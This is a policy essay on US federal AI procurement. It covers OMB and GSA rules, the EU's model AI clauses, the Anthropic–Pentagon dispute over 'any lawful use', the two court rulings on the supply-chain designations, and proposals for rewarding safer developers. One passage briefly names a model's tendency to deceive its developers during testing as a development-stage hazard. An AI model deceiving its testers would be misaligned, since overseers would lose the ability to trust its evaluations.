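GSA's clause falls under broader instructions from the White House budget office, the most important of which are two memoranda from April 2025. One of them, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. If a system's output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide for human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases.

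M-25-22, the memorandum on how agencies buy AI, mostly covers competition, data and dependence on a single supplier, and it tells agencies to favour American products. GSA's March ban on foreign components went further, but the June draft returned to wording close to the memorandum's. The law firm Bradley (2026) expects the council that writes the general federal purchasing rules to follow with its own version of such terms. A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, carries out the executive order on unbiased AI.

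Together, these documents leave most of the safety assessment to the agency that uses the system. This is reasonable for hazards that depend on how the system is used, such as a model wrongly denying someone benefits. But an agency is poorly placed to assess hazards that arise during development, such as theft of a model's weights or a model's tendency to deceive its developers in testing. The memoranda also do not cover national security systems, where some of the most dangerous uses are likely to occur.

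European public buyers have a more detailed model to copy. In March 2025, a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for AI, with a lighter version for most systems and a full version for those that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as systems used to screen job applicants. The full version requires the supplier to maintain a risk-management system, technical documentation and logs, and to provide for human oversight, accuracy and security. It also allows the buyer to audit compliance.

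The European clauses are voluntary, so they may not be widely used. Their advantage is that the full version follows duties the AI Act is phasing in for every seller of a high-risk system, so a supplier that prepares for the law has little reason to make a separate version of its system for public customers. In the United States, a supplier that meets GSA's terms can drop them for private customers, because no federal law imposes similar terms on everyone. Neither set of clauses was written for weapons or intelligence work, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

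### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for military customers to allow work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

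These prohibitions existed only in the contract. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used its model. Their effectiveness as a safety measure therefore depended on the Pentagon complying with them.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a risk to its supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

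Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

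Anthropic defended its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance on different grounds. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Anthropic offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

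The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding which lawful military operations could go ahead. Its negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a conflict. He said the company had suggested that officials call it for permission if they needed an exception to its restrictions. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic had told the Pentagon before the designation that it did not object to that use.

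Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the Pentagon's case more generally. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it. This argument is serious because a commander cannot plan around a system if its maker may dispute the meaning of "surveillance" or "autonomous" halfway through an operation.

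This argument is strongest against vague restrictions and requirements to ask permission. A precise restriction agreed in advance creates less uncertainty, because the commander already knows which uses are ruled out. Whether a company should set such limits at all is a harder question. If the law has not kept up with the technology, someone has to decide what happens until it does. Elected officials have a better claim to make that decision than a company does, but they are also the customer, so the restriction would limit their own conduct.

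### Two courts, two designations

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington. The two courts reached opposite results a month apart.

Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco struck down the first designation on 27 August. It relied on a 2010 law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic fitted this description. A deployed Claude model cannot change by itself, Anthropic cannot access it to alter it or shut it down, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the main reason left was its lack of trust in the company.

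Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security only days before declaring Anthropic a danger. She cited an email that Michael sent Amodei on the morning of 4 March, after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to an agreement. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a proper hearing. She blocked the government-wide ban and the order to military contractors, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

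On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which defines risk more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, Judge Gregory Katsas read the law to cover "any person" who manipulates a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. He accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions".

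The majority also took a different view of the technology. It was willing to assume that Anthropic could not reach a model already in use, but it reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon could not go on using old models "trapped in amber". Both courts can be right about this. Tests can show how the present version behaves, but they give the customer no control over how the developer will train the next one. Since that is true of every supplier of a frontier model, it explains why the Pentagon might want strong contract terms better than why Anthropic alone should be a risk.

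On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on AI regulation. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it required deliberate and deceptive subversion. In her view, the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being labeled a national security threat.

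Her warning matters for safety terms in general. A supplier often knows better than its customer what its product cannot safely do, so the customer benefits if the supplier states those limits in the contract. If stating a limit can get a supplier excluded from the customer's whole supply chain, other developers have a reason not to disclose theirs. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could still negotiate limits with suppliers it trusts, but suppliers have less power to insist on them.

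Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November, so the designation remained in force (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

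Meanwhile, civilian agencies were getting better terms from Anthropic. In October GSA expanded its agreement with the company, and agencies now get 40 percent off the price of Claude with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). One part of the government was promoting a product that another part had excluded as a security risk. Suppliers cannot easily tell what the government wants from them when its departments disagree this much.

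### The government's share of AI revenue

The dispute gives a rough idea of how much a government can influence a frontier developer by buying its product. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million over two years, Anthropic would have received $100 million a year. In February 2026, the month of the ultimatum, the company announced that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so the contract was worth at most 0.7 percent of its revenue.

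OpenAI also had a Pentagon agreement with a $200 million ceiling. It reported annual revenue of more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, so even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in a single year, it would have provided less than 1 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

The civilian price was even lower, at $1 per user under Anthropic's earlier agreement with GSA. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reports that the company extended that agreement to the end of October. The table compares some levels of government spending with Anthropic's February revenue.

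| Government spending in a year | Share of $14 billion | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million (three million users at $1 each) | 0.02 percent | About 2 hours |
| $100 million (the Pentagon agreement at its ceiling) | 0.7 percent | 2.6 days |
| $1 billion (hypothetical) | 7 percent | 26 days |

These figures leave out sales through contractors and cloud companies, which could be much larger than the direct contracts. They also compare a ceiling with actual revenue, which overstates the government's share. Direct federal purchases probably make up about 1 percent of a leading developer's revenue or less. The share has probably fallen since February, because private demand for AI has grown quickly. To provide a tenth of Anthropic's revenue at the February rate, the government would have had to spend $1.4 billion a year with the company, more than 40 percent of the value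 of all federal AI contracts in 2022.

Anthropic's decision fits this estimate. Accepting the Pentagon's term would have required almost no engineering, since the two restrictions were only contract language, but the company still chose to lose the sale. It may have valued its reputation with employees and other customers at more than $100 million a year, and it said that dropping the restrictions would erode its founding purpose. A developer willing to give up a federal contract to keep two restrictions might also do so to avoid an expensive safety requirement.

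The government has more influence over AI developers than its share of their revenue suggests, because they evidently want federal customers for more than immediate income. Otherwise they would not sell to them for $1 per user. They may hope to win larger contracts later, or to reassure banks and hospitals by having a government customer. GSA could ask for safety terms in return, but so far it has used much of its bargaining power to obtain low prices.

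The other reason is the government's power over a supplier's other customers. Anthropic claims that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That would be at least ten times the value of the whole contract. Anthropic had an interest in showing serious harm, but a loss much larger than the contract is plausible because Hegseth's order threatened every business relationship between Anthropic and a military contractor, even those that involved no military work. Lin found this part of the order unlawful, so a government that wanted to use purchasing for safety could not rely on similar threats.

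The Pentagon also had alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the deadline. A buyer that wants fewer restrictions can use competition between developers to get them, because it needs only one developer to accept. If the buyer instead wants more safety, it needs at least one good supplier to accept its terms, and it gets a better price if several do.

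### Proposals to buy from safer developers

Two proposals would use federal purchasing to reward safety directly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, wants developers to undergo a safety review before they can receive government contracts. Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation*, which also proposed the presidential safety medal, proposes that agencies give priority to developers with strong safety records when they buy AI.

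Unlike GSA's clause, a review before the contract lets the agency learn about a problem before its work depends on the model. The review could also cover how the developer protects its model weights and tests unreleased models, which no agency can learn by prompting the finished product. One review could serve every agency, as a FedRAMP approval does for cloud services.

Deciding what counts as passing a review is difficult. A reviewer could reasonably require specific precautions, such as outside testing, protection against theft and a plan for withdrawing a dangerous model, but could not certify that the model is safe. Reviews would also have to keep up with new releases, or agencies would press for exceptions.

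Giving priority to safer developers is a milder measure, because an agency could still buy from anyone, but it would also be worth less to the winner. If a strong safety record counted as much as a 10 percent lower price, it would give a company a $10 million advantage on a contract worth $100 million a year. That is about six hours of Anthropic's revenue at the February rate. It might decide which of two similar companies wins the contract, but it would not cover the cost of delaying a major release by a week.

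A safety record is also hard to judge fairly. A developer that looks hard for problems and publishes them will seem to have a worse record than one that does neither, so the preference could discourage the disclosures that GSA's clause requires. If admitting a weakened safeguard costs a developer $10 million in lost priority, and a concealed one has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, the penalty for concealment must exceed $100 million to make disclosure cheaper on average. If regular government tests raise the chance of discovery to 50 percent, a penalty of just over $20 million is enough. An agency that wants to reward safety records should therefore penalize a problem it discovers itself much more heavily than one the developer reports.

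Small developers might find either measure harder to satisfy than large developers would. They have fewer staff to prepare for a review, and a new company has no safety record. Open models present a different problem, because a contractor may supply one whose developer never agreed to any terms. White House officials said in August that the government would examine only closed models for potential security risks, though they added that this could change. If a review of suppliers' models also excluded open models, suppliers could avoid it by offering one.

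Recent events most strongly support the objection about political misuse. Within one year, the government used its purchasing rules to demand neutrality from language models and to punish a developer that insisted on two restrictions. Officials with broad power to decide which developers are "safe" could favour companies they like, and the label would make their decisions harder to criticise. Published criteria, testers who do not report to the purchasing agency, and a right to respond before losing a contract would reduce this risk. Anthropic got no chance to respond before either designation took effect. A review without these protections might still find real problems, but developers and private customers would have little reason to trust its results.
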